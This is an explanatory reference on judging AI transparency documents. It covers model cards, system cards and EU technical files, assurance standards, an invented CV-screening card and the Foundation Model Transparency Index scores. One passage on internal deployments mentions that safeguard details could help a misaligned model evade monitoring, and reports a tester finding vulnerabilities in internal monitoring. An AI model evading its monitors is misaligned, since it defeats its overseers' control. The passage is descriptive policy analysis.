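# Measuring whether AI transparency and documentation are adequate, and what counts as full implementation

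## What documents describe an AI system, and for whom?

AI documentation is the written information that developers and organisations using AI give other people about a system, including its purpose, the data that went into it, its test results and where it fails. Some of it is public, and some goes only to customers or regulators. The main formats date from 2018 onwards, and they overlap. Researchers, campaign groups and public authorities now score these documents to judge how transparent a company is. To interpret a score, readers need to know what kind of document was scored and who it was written for.

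### Datasheets, factsheets and model cards

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so gaps and errors in the data tend to reappear in the model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposes documenting datasets the way the electronics industry documents components, each of which comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The datasheet, first circulated as a draft in March 2018, is a questionnaire in seven parts: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The people who built the dataset fill it in for people who are considering using it. Questions include how many items the dataset contains, whether the people in it consented, and how much the crowdworkers earned.

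Companies' willingness to answer questions also shaped the datasheet format. Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology firms. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions that asked directly about regulatory compliance with factual ones. They state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

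In August, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) at IBM Research proposed in *FactSheets* to document the finished service a customer buys, rather than just its data. A service that translates speech, for example, may chain together several models trained on many datasets. The factsheet is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that its product meets a standard. The supplier describes the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the record of which data and model versions went into it) for the customer to read. The supplier also runs the tests, whereas American law requires independent laboratories to test children's products. Arnold and colleagues recognized that a supplier free to choose its own metrics and test conditions may choose flattering ones, so they wanted standard tests precise enough for customers to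 repeat. They expected outside certification only for the highest-stakes uses.

Two months later, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. The record has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The proposal's distinctive requirement was separate test results for different groups of people, and for combinations such as older women. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, the detector was wrong far more often when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it gave that label to people in other groups. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference.

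The developer writes the model card. Its intended readers include engineers, policymakers, organisations choosing a product and people whom the model affects, and it is hard to serve them all in two pages. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it, and they doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards.

### System cards and technical files

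People usually encounter a model as part of a product, in which one or more models sit behind filters, instructions and an interface. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, February 2022) proposed the system card, an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. Meta introduced its pilot, which covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed, in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) instead credits the name to Gursoy and Kakadiaris, also in 2022.

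The term "system card" now covers two different kinds of document. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a card last updated in June 2026, explains to ordinary users how the company selects and ranks what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their new models as technical reports on capabilities, safety tests and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) add in *Blueprints of Trust* that Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose, while Google favours model cards. They argue that the lack of a common structure will confuse buyers who want to compare products. Evaluators have the same problem, and they cannot work out what a document covers from its title alone.

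Regulators can ask for more than any of these documents contain. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires a technical file for "high-risk" systems, a class that includes software for screening job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider must write the file before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date. The file is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess whether a product complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include design choices and trade-offs, the origin and labelling of the data, human oversight, cybersecurity, and test logs and reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". A model card typically gives a test result, but the technical file must also include the log behind that result and the name of someone responsible for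 it. The provider must then keep the file available to the authorities for ten years, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*.

### An invented model card

The fictional card below describes a model that sorts CVs. Its five fields are based on the sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | ShortlistAid 2.1, released in March 2026 by Tarn Software. A language model that scores each CV from 0 to 100 for fit with a job advertisement. |
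| Intended use | Ranking English-language applications for office jobs. A recruiter reads every CV before rejecting anyone. Not for promotions or dismissals. |
| Training data | 412,000 CVs from 38 client employers, 2017 to 2024, each with a label showing whether the applicant got an interview. Tarn removed names and photographs. |
| Test results | Tarn used 6,000 CVs that the model had not seen. Recruiters had interviewed 1,200 of these applicants, half of them women. The model put 81% of the 1,200 in its top third: 80% of the women and 82% of the men. |
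| Limitations | Less accurate for people with career gaps of over two years. No tests on CVs translated into English. |

A buyer can check most of the model details by opening the product. The buyer can also partly check the limitations by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap and comparing the scores. Nobody outside Tarn can confirm that the company ran no tests on translated CVs, though a firm has little reason to invent such an admission.

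The first sentence of the intended use says what Tarn's product is for, which is Tarn's decision, so there is nothing to check. The second says that recruiters at Tarn's customers read every CV. Each customer can find out whether its own recruiters do this, but an applicant cannot, and Tarn may well not know. As it stands, the second sentence is a stated intention.

Readers cannot check the description of the training data. The CVs belong to the client employers and contain personal information, so Tarn will not publish them, and only someone with access to its records could count them or confirm that the names were removed. The format has long had this weakness. One of the two sample cards that Mitchell and colleagues published, for a model that detects abusive comments, lists its training data as proprietary. Readers can still infer that Tarn's model has probably learned the recruiters'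 prejudices along with their judgement, because it learned from past decisions about whom to interview.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the test results, which look like the firmest part of the card, because the test CVs are private as well. A buyer could run the model on its own past applications, but that would be a different test. Mitchell and colleagues recommended public test data for this reason. They also recommended confidence intervals, which Tarn left out. With 600 women and 600 men, the two-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points either way. The true gap could be six points in the men's favour, or it could slightly favour the women, so "80% and 82%" is not good evidence of equal treatment.

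### Adequate for which reader?

Whether the card is adequate depends on who is reading it. It has most of what a personnel manager needs to decide whether to try the product. It has too little for a regulator deciding whether the product is lawful, who would also want the test logs. A researcher comparing several CV-screening models needs a test that the other developers have run too. An applicant who came 212th wants to know that a model ranked her, what lowered her score and whom to ask for a second look, but the card includes none of this.

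In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (September 2026), Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that companies should publish reports so that readers can make informed decisions, and that different readers have different decisions to make. Investors allocate capital, governments make and enforce policy, civil society groups defend people's rights, and AI researchers work on safety. The two writers take the test of materiality from financial reporting: information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's primary users. Benchmark scores may be material to a researcher but not to an investor. Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, whose draft disclosure recommendations the article promotes, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

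No single report will satisfy everyone. But the materiality test depends on who the "primary users" are, and in practice the company writing the report usually picks them. Tarn could write for investors, leave out everything the applicant needs and still pass the test. An evaluator therefore has to decide independently of the company which reader and which decision the report should serve, preferably before reading it.

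Standards bodies have begun to set out what different audiences need to know about an AI system. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes a draft standard for autonomous systems that rates transparency on a separate scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For a user, transparency might mean that a care robot can answer "why did you do that?" in plain words. A certifier needs at least the documents showing how the maker tested the robot and, at higher levels, the source code and anything else needed to repeat the tests. A system can score well on one scale and badly on another. ISO (2025) has since published a taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, that relates each item of information about an AI system to the objectives of different stakeholders.

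### Is it there, is it true, is it useful?

For a given reader, an evaluator can ask whether the information is present, true and useful. A document can meet any one of these criteria and fail the others.

Presence is the easiest to measure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, who study how well language models write model cards from research papers, define completeness as a fraction:

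completeness = (fields filled in both the card and a reference card) ÷ (fields filled in the reference card)

A card that covers five of Mitchell's nine sections scores 5/9, or 56%, against a reference card that covers all nine. The score doesn't depend on whether the entries are correct, so it would be the same if Tarn had written four million CVs instead of 412,000. Zhang and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source in the machine-written cards. Human authors may behave differently, but they are also tempted to write something rather than leave a section blank.

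Correctness, meaning whether the information is true, is harder to establish because the evaluator needs the model, the data or the original records as well as the document. Most scoring schemes don't check it, so a high score reflects only what a company has published.

Accurate information can also be useless if readers don't know how it was produced. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one language model for stereotyped wording about four groups (Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women). They used four kinds of prompt and took a 5% rate of stereotyped keywords as the level at which a typical auditor would flag the model. The rate exceeded 5% for every group when the model continued a story and for no group when it wrote a personnel memo. Descriptions of job applicants fell in between. An auditor could therefore fail the model using only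 stories or pass it using only memos, and report correct figures either way. A buyer who reads "no group above 5%" cannot tell whether the figure applies to their intended use unless they know which prompts produced it.

The IEEE draft's definition of transparency requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and presented in a form that is meaningful to the person receiving it. Whether that person then acts differently is an empirical question.

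### Public and confidential disclosure

Some information can reach the right reader without being public. Anyone can read and dispute a public disclosure. A confidential disclosure goes to a regulator, an auditor or another named recipient, who must protect it, so the developer can be more exact.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that the subject of the information should determine who receives it. Details of how a developer builds and deploys its most advanced models, including training runs still in progress, would go only to government. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information of their own. They concede that the line is hard to draw. For example, a new technique for making a model follow instructions safely is both a safeguard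 and a capability that competitors would like to have.

The case for secrecy is strongest where publication could do harm. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider models that AI companies use for their own research, sometimes before any public release. A full account of the safeguards on these models could help an attacker or a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) evade them. News that a company had shifted much of its computing power to internal research could push rivals to speed up. The paper proposes that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. Such access can reveal problems that no published card would. The paper reports that a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks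 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* is a working example of graded disclosure. It is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. Tick-boxes beside each item show whether it is meant for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, the firms that build on the model. Each recipient can also get the same fact at a different precision. The AI Office may get a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) to two significant figures, while the others get only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. For the computing power used in training, the AI Office gets two significant figures, national authorities get the order of magnitude and downstream providers get nothing.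 Downstream providers should receive the information meant for them without asking, while the authorities have to request it, state a legal basis and a purpose, and keep what they receive confidential.

The value of confidential disclosure depends on what the recipient can do with it. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have secure systems, technical competence, the legal power to act and independence, a combination they say governments have yet to develop. A regulator without the staff to read a technical file gives the public very little protection, even if the file is complete. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company has told the regulator everything or told nobody anything. When an evaluator working from public sources records "nothing found", this describes only the public record, and the regulator may hold much more.

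## How does an evaluator tell a stated intention from a verified disclosure?

"We test every release for bias" might describe a company's plan, its normal practice or something an outsider has confirmed, and the wording doesn't show which. Auditors have long dealt with this problem, first in company accounts and later in areas such as data security. Their standards set out which kinds of evidence support which conclusions. The standards have little to do with AI, but most of their reasoning applies to a model card without much adjustment.

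The broadest assurance standard is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which covers assurance on almost anything except historical financial information. In an assurance engagement, an examiner judges a description against agreed criteria and gathers enough evidence to justify other people's confidence in it. Vague criteria make this judgment unreliable, and the IAASB rejects wording such as "in substantial compliance" because it may mislead readers. It also counts omissions as misstatements. If the criteria call for results by age group and Tarn Software, the invented CV-screening firm, leaves out applicants over fifty, its bias report is misstated even if every figure in it is right.

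### Design, operation and dates

Auditors call a routine that prevents or catches errors a "control." Tarn, for example, might have a rule that no version goes out until an engineer has run a bias test and a manager has signed off the result. An auditor would assess such a rule under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies. The auditor checks the rule's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if competent people with the right authority carried it out as prescribed, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether such people actually carry it out that way.

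Tarn's rule could be well designed but widely ignored. Staff could also follow it faithfully and still miss the problem, if the test compares men with women and the model's real weakness is in handling older applicants. A policy document is evidence only of how a rule was designed, and many AI disclosures are policy documents.

The period that the evidence covers also matters. Software firms often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines their controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months, according to Wolters Kluwer (2022). In the Cloud Security Alliance's example of Type 2 testing, the auditor samples people who left the company during the period and confirms that it revoked their access. A written policy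 on leavers or a demonstration on the day of the visit would not be enough to pass.

The AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), from the American accountants' professional body, lists what a Type 2 report contains. Management describes the system and asserts in writing that the controls worked "throughout the specified period". The auditor gives an opinion on that assertion and describes the tests and their results. Anyone quoting such a report should check which part the quotation comes from, because the assertion is only the company's own claim.

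The IAASB notes that assurance about a period generally takes more work than assurance about a moment, and that a conclusion about a process doesn't extend past the end of the period covered. The examiner offers no opinion on whether the process will keep working after that. If a developer updates its model every month, even a good report goes out of date quickly, so an evaluator should attach a date and version number to every finding.

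### Limited and reasonable assurance

The amount of work examiners do also varies, and their reports should make clear how much they did. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the examiner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then concludes positively that Tarn prepared its bias figures, in all material respects, according to the criteria. In a limited assurance engagement, the examiner does less work and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the figures were materially wrong. The IAASB requires a limited assurance report to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have provided.

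Reasonable and limited assurance require different work, although their conclusions sound alike to most readers. For reasonable assurance, the examiner must evaluate the design of the relevant controls and establish that the company has put them into effect, which takes more than questioning the staff responsible. For limited assurance, it may be enough to understand how the company prepared its figures and look into the places where errors are likely.

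Sometimes the examiner cannot get the evidence at either level, for example if Tarn refuses to show its test CVs. If no other procedure supplies it, the examiner has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. The IAASB also treats a refusal to provide a requested statement as evidence. AI evaluators could usefully do the same by recording what they asked for and did not get.

### Why asking is not enough

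The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance.

With inquiry, the evaluator asks Tarn's engineer whether she runs the bias test before each release. She may describe the rule instead of what happens in a busy week, or she may not want to contradict her manager. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, gives more weight in its *Requirements* for evidence to people who can speak freely, have direct knowledge and are unbiased. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control works, even with an ideal witness.

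Watching the engineer run the test is better. But *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, warns that an observation is evidence only about the moment it was made, and that people may work differently when an auditor is watching.

Inspection means reading the log and the sign-off. The IAASB considers a record written at the time more reliable than a later spoken account. But because the company produced the record, the PCAOB expects auditors to test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls over it.

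In re-performance, the evaluator runs the bias test again on the same model and the same CVs, and compares the answers. This method ranks highest because it doesn't depend on the engineer's memory or the company's filing.

Examiners must ask management for a written statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of, but under the IAASB's standard such statements are never sufficient on their own. By the same logic, a developer's answers to an evaluator's questionnaire are still inquiry, and no stronger as evidence, even if the chief executive signed them. GAO also states that a large volume of evidence cannot make up for evidence that is irrelevant or unreliable, and this applies equally to a 200-page system card.

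### Five levels of evidence

The scale below applies these ideas to AI disclosures. It is this reference's own synthesis, and no standards body has published it.

| Level | Test | Acceptable evidence | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Nothing found | A documented search turns up no statement on the point. | The evaluator's log of places, search terms and dates. | The company disclosed the information under another title, or only to a regulator. |
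| 1. Stated intent | The organisation says that it does, or will do, a specific thing. | A dated policy, a public commitment or an interview answer. | "We take fairness seriously", which names no activity. |
| 2. Published disclosure | Specific information about an identified system has reached its intended readers. | An archived copy showing the date, model version and method. | A results page for an older version of the model. |
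| 3. Evidenced practice | Records made at the time show that the activity took place as described, for the whole period claimed. | Logs, test outputs and sign-offs that the evaluator chose from a complete list. | A few tidy examples that the company picked, or records that staff wrote up for the audit. |
| 4. Verified disclosure | An independent party has checked the content against the system, the data or the original records, and it held up. | A repeat of the test, or an assurance report naming the claim, version, method and result. | A certificate for something else, such as the company's management procedures. |

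Each evidence grade should apply to one claim about one system over a stated period. A single grade for a whole company would average across claims and hide the ones that matter most to a particular reader. The evaluator should also grade testing and disclosure separately, because a developer can have perfect test logs without publishing any results.

Level 4 includes both limited and reasonable assurance, which is a generous rating for limited assurance, so the evaluator should record the degree of assurance next to the number. A claim does not reach level 4 if the examiner only interviewed managers.

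The scale has no number for a false claim. When a check shows that a published figure is wrong, grading it 2 would suggest that nobody had checked it, so the evaluator should record it as contradicted and explain why.

Anyone with a web browser can apply levels 0 to 2. Level 3 requires the company's records, which outsiders can see only if the company agrees or a law compels it. For certain claims, a technical test can sometimes take an outsider straight to level 4. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can discover by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer reported its data workers' pay accurately. For claims like these, an outsider without access has to stop at level 2, even if the company is honest.

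### Tarn's twelve releases

Suppose Tarn writes on its website, "We test every release of ShortlistAid for bias and publish the results." Tarn made twelve releases in the year to March 2026, ending with version 2.1.

The evaluator reads the sentence and grades it 1. The present tense doesn't change the grade, since companies often describe their policies that way. She also notices two claims in the sentence, that Tarn tests every release and that it publishes the results. The sentence also implies that the published figures are right.

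She then finds a results page with separate figures for men and women for each of the twelve releases. That is level 2, and on completeness alone Tarn would score 12 out of 12. Anyone can confirm that the figures are there, but that doesn't establish that they came from tests.

Tarn agrees to open its files. The evaluator needs a list of releases from a source other than the testing team, such as the update notices sent to customers, because a release the team forgot could also be missing from its own list. She confirms from the notices that there were twelve releases. She finds a dated log, a version identifier and a manager's sign-off for nine of them, and nothing for the other three. Testing has therefore reached level 3 for 75% of releases, but the claim as Tarn worded it, with "every", stays at level 2.

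Tarn may have run the tests and lost the records, or it may have copied the figures from the previous release. The evaluator should look for other evidence of testing, such as saved model outputs or bills for computing time, and raise the grade if she finds it. The type of release also matters. If all three releases with missing records were urgent fixes, Tarn probably doesn't follow its rule under pressure, and it will probably release the next urgent fix untested too.

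An auditor might be more lenient with Tarn's rule than with its sentence, because the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time, while one miss makes "every release" false. Even for the rule, three misses in twelve would be hard to excuse. Tarn could reach level 3 honestly by writing "We have records of bias tests for nine of our last twelve releases."

Finally, the evaluator repeats the test for version 2.1. According to Tarn's published figures, the model put 80% of the women and 82% of the men in its top third. She runs the saved model on the same CVs and gets 76% and 82%. With 600 women in the test, that is 24 fewer in the top third. The choice of CVs can't explain the difference, because she used the same ones.

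The IAASB and the PCAOB both require further work to resolve conflicts between pieces of evidence. Language models can give slightly different answers to the same input, so the evaluator should repeat the run several times. If the women's figure stays close to 76%, she should compare the version identifier in Tarn's log with the version that customers received. Tarn may have changed the model between testing and release. The test would then be genuine but would apply to a different model, and the number of releases with evidence of testing would fall from nine to eight.

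The discrepancy is large enough to matter to a buyer. The published two-point gap was within the margin of error, but a six-point gap has a 95% margin of about 4.6 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator should record the figure for version 2.1 as contradicted. The other releases with sound logs keep their level 3 for testing, but nobody has confirmed their published figures. The only test she has repeated contradicted the published figure, so she has good reason to repeat more.

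### How many records are enough?

With only twelve releases, the evaluator should check them all. If she had drawn three at random, she would have had a 38% chance of picking only releases with records and missing the problem. If she had drawn five, the chance would still have been 16%.

Other claims cover too many events to check them all. According to Tarn's model card, a recruiter reads every CV before rejecting anyone. Suppose one large customer rejected 40,000 applicants last year, and its software logs who opened each CV. The evaluator draws n rejections at random and finds a log entry for each one. How high could the failure rate be among the rejections the evaluator didn't check?

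If the true failure rate is p, each randomly chosen record is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 25 records in a sample are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 11%. The bound falls to 5% with 59 clean records and to 1% with 299. For samples above about 30, it is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of records. Financial auditors make a similar allowance. In GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), "basic precision" is the minimum margin for sampling risk, which remains even when the auditor finds no misstatements in the sample.

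Finding no failures in 59 records out of 40,000 is compatible with as many as 2,000 people whose CVs no recruiter opened. No sample can prove that a recruiter opened every CV, though a single failure disproves it. One failure also raises the sample needed to support a 5% upper bound on the failure rate from 59 records to 93.

The formula works only if the evaluator draws the records at random from a complete list. If the customer chooses the 59 records, the evaluator can't use the formula to draw conclusions about the rest. The PCAOB does not let auditors project results from hand-picked items to the whole set, although GAO says a targeted selection can be effective when auditors already know where the risks are.

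The evaluator also has to start from the rejections and look for each one in the log of opened CVs. If she starts from the log instead, she will never find a rejection without a log entry. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with training data, where it is easier to check that a developer used the data it disclosed than to check that it left no data out.

The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before being reassured by a count of zero. For example, a log entry proves that someone opened the CV, but the recruiter may have closed it two seconds later.

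### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies increasingly point to certification under ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of responsible AI. The standard, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Independent certification bodies audit organisations and issue the certificates. An auditor usually reviews the documents first, then uses interviews and samples of records to check whether staff follow them. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year.

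A certificate would be stronger evidence than a promise, because it would mean that an outsider had examined Tarn's procedures and found that Tarn was following them, at least in the cases sampled. It could justify level 4 for the claim "Tarn has a procedure for assessing the risks of its AI systems", so long as its scope covers ShortlistAid. Readers need to check the scope, because a company can certify just one product line or office. They should also ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the controls it has adopted from the standard and justifies leaving out the others.

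The certificate does not show that a particular model card is accurate. The auditor may have reviewed the paperwork for two other releases without opening the card for version 2.1, and had no duty to rerun the bias test. The certificate makes the claim that the model put 80% of the women in its top third somewhat more believable, because auditors trust a company's internal records more when the controls over them work. But someone still has to check the figure, so the certificate does not raise the claim's grade.

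Badges can cause the same confusion. The IAASB tells examiners not to report a conclusion with a badge or other symbol unless the written report is also readily available. In practice, buyers often see only the badge. According to the AICPA, for instance, a SOC 2 report is restricted to readers who know enough about the system to interpret it, which excludes the general public.

### Do audits reward paperwork?

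Critics object that such methods favour developers that keep the best records. Tarn could move from level 2 to level 3 by hiring someone to archive its test logs, without making its model any fairer. A small developer that tests carefully but keeps poor records would stay at level 2. Shen and colleagues cite a related charge of "transparency-washing", that disclosure can serve large technology companies by creating an illusion of change. They also warn that developers may comply with disclosure rules without changing how they behave.

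The objection is largely right about level 3. Record-keeping deserves some reward, because without logs Tarn's own managers could not know that three releases might have gone untested. But logs are fairly easy to produce once a company knows what the auditor will ask for. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year, partly to make them unpredictable. It also recognizes that at small companies with little documentation, auditors may get enough evidence by questioning staff and either watching the work or repeating it. Similarly, an evaluator who can rerun the bias test does not need elaborate records.

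Re-performing a test does not correct flaws in its design, however. Tarn's bias test looks only at applicants whom recruiters had already chosen to interview. If the recruiters passed over qualified women and the model learned to do the same, those women are not among the 1,200 people in the results. The evaluator could repeat the test on every release, reproduce Tarn's figures exactly and still learn nothing about the women who were passed over. An auditor whom Tarn pays to check its figures against Tarn's own criteria has little reason to mention this gap. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the test is worth running before she grades the evidence that Tarn ran it.

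## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index turn disclosure into a score?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on a fixed list of 100 questions about foundation models, another name for general-purpose AI models. A company gets one point for each question it answers well enough, and its score is the total. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton published the first edition in October 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which came out in December 2025 and appears to be the latest.

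### From question to score

The team calls each question an indicator. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Every indicator has a name, a one-sentence definition, notes on what earns the point and an invented example of a good answer. The team first sent companies these examples in 2025, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples.

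The team contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report answering all 100 questions about its flagship model. Seven agreed. Of the companies that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer and another said its staff were too busy. To avoid leaving out important developers, the team wrote reports on six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, using material those companies had already published. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia also declined, but the team did not write reports on them, so they have no score.

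Two team members scored each answer separately, then discussed the 11% of cases where they disagreed. Each company had a week to first respond to its draft scores, and emails and meetings often followed. On average, companies corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. The final mean was 40.7, so nearly a quarter of the points came from this last round. Some of those points probably corrected the team's oversights, while others went to companies that published more after seeing which points they had missed.

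### Two of IBM's answers

One indicator covers "train-test overlap", which is how many of the questions used to test a model were also in its training data. A model trained on the questions can do well from memory. Outsiders usually cannot measure the overlap because developers often keep their training data private, as *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) explains.

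To earn the point, a developer must give the overlap for every capability test whose results it reports and explain how it calculated the figures. The sample answer lists four tests, with overlaps from 1.6% to 9%. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* is one of 13 such reports from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the index. In it, IBM wrote that it had not measured overlap for its Granite 3 models but would publish figures for Granite 4. The team rightly gave no point for this promise. OpenAI also received no point, and its entry in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is "Not disclosed".

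No company earned this point, although the 2024 paper found that 9 of 30 developers reported overlap. The two surveys covered different developers, and the index's requirement of a figure for every test is hard to meet.

IBM did better on the computing power used in the final training run. The notes for this indicator ask for the number of arithmetic operations, to at least one significant figure, with an explanation of the method. The figure should cover every stage of training. IBM showed its calculation, in which a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour:

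6.8 × 10^17 operations per GPU-hour × 832,102 GPU-hours = 5.66 × 10^23 operations

The scorers wrote down the total and awarded the point. They did not have to decide whether it was right, but IBM's other answers allow a rough check. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. IBM reports 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens:

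6 × (8 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 5.76 × 10^23 operations

This is within 2% of IBM's figure, which makes the figure more believable. IBM's answers on hardware and duration fit less well. It reports training the model on 768 chips over 120 days, which would be about 2.2 million GPU-hours if every chip ran throughout, more than two and a half times the 832,102 it gives elsewhere. IBM may have paused the training or used fewer chips for part of the time, but it does not explain the gap, and the team awarded the points for both answers without mentioning it.

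IBM also used its GPU-hours figure to estimate energy use, carbon emissions and water use. If that figure were wrong, five of IBM's answers would be wrong, but IBM would still have all five points.

The index lists IBM's flagship model as Granite 3.3, but the computing figure is for Granite 3.0. IBM says a change after the decimal point in its version numbers can mean new fine-tuning or a revised second phase of training, so the figure probably leaves out some of the computing used to produce Granite 3.3.

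### Points for not knowing

A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information or is not allowed to share it. Wan and colleagues introduced more of these exceptions in 2025 because earlier editions had scored companies on disclosing facts that only another firm could supply, such as the energy used by a rented data centre. The exceptions are reasonable, because knowing that IBM holds no data on how outside customers use Granite is useful, and penalising the company for admitting it would encourage vagueness.

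But the total no longer shows whether a company disclosed the information or explained why it didn't. IBM earned four of the five points for usage data, three of them for saying it had none. A reader who saw only "80%" would expect the report to include some usage figures.

The team's own summary has the same problem. One indicator covers risk test results from before and after safety training. IBM replied that it had not measured the risks beforehand because the tests could not be run on the model at that stage. The team accepted this explanation and awarded IBM the point. Wan and colleagues then count IBM among three companies that disclose how effective their safeguards are.

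Similar rules gave IBM the point for free researcher access but not OpenAI. OpenAI described a programme that gives researchers up to $1,000 of credit to use its models and reviews applications every three months. It got no point because it had not published its selection criteria or a policy on when applicants would hear back. IBM offers credits only to academics in its joint laboratory with MIT and to businesses it invites. It got the point after stating that it had no process open to the public. This is defensible as a score for disclosure, but as a score for openness to research it would rank the two companies the wrong way round.

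The team does not accept every reason a company gives for not disclosing something. IBM said it could not name the five businesses that used Granite most because it had no usage data. The team denied IBM the point because IBM could have ranked its customers by revenue.

### Does anyone check the answers?

Wan and colleagues describe no step for comparing a company's answers with its model, data or internal records. The scorers decide whether an answer meets the written rule. When the team gathers information itself, it looks only at what the company has published, so it would not search for a newspaper investigation that contradicted the company. The team sends each report to the company for validation before publication, which is not an independent check.

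On this reference's scale of evidence, most points therefore correspond to level 2, a published disclosure. Some correspond only to level 1, such as a point for a company's plans for future models. IBM earned another point for stating that it would hold back any model that averaged below 0.8 on a particular safety test. The rule is clear and useful, but someone would need to see IBM's release records to know whether the company follows it.

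A few points rest on better evidence. If a company says that anyone can download its model's weights, or parameters, a scorer can check the download page. That is enough for level 4, but only for the claim that the weights are available. Wan and colleagues identify six indicators that depend on something public, including the change log and the terms of use.

A company earns the point for one indicator if a third party has direct access to its training data, whatever that party does with the access. For this indicator, IBM named Schellman, the firm that audited it for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Such an audit need not test any particular statement about the data, so a company can earn the point without outside verification of what it says about the data.

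A zero is hard to interpret too, because it can mean that the company disclosed nothing or that its answer was incomplete. OpenAI named several outside bodies that had tested its o3 model before release, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI got no point for disclosing special access because the scorers couldn't tell whether the list was complete. An evaluator who saw only the zero and recorded "nothing found" would be wrong, so grading the evidence requires reading the answers as well as the scores. The team publishes every answer with the reason for its score.

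### The December 2025 results

The table gives the total scores for all 13 companies. A dash means that the company was not in that edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Author of 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
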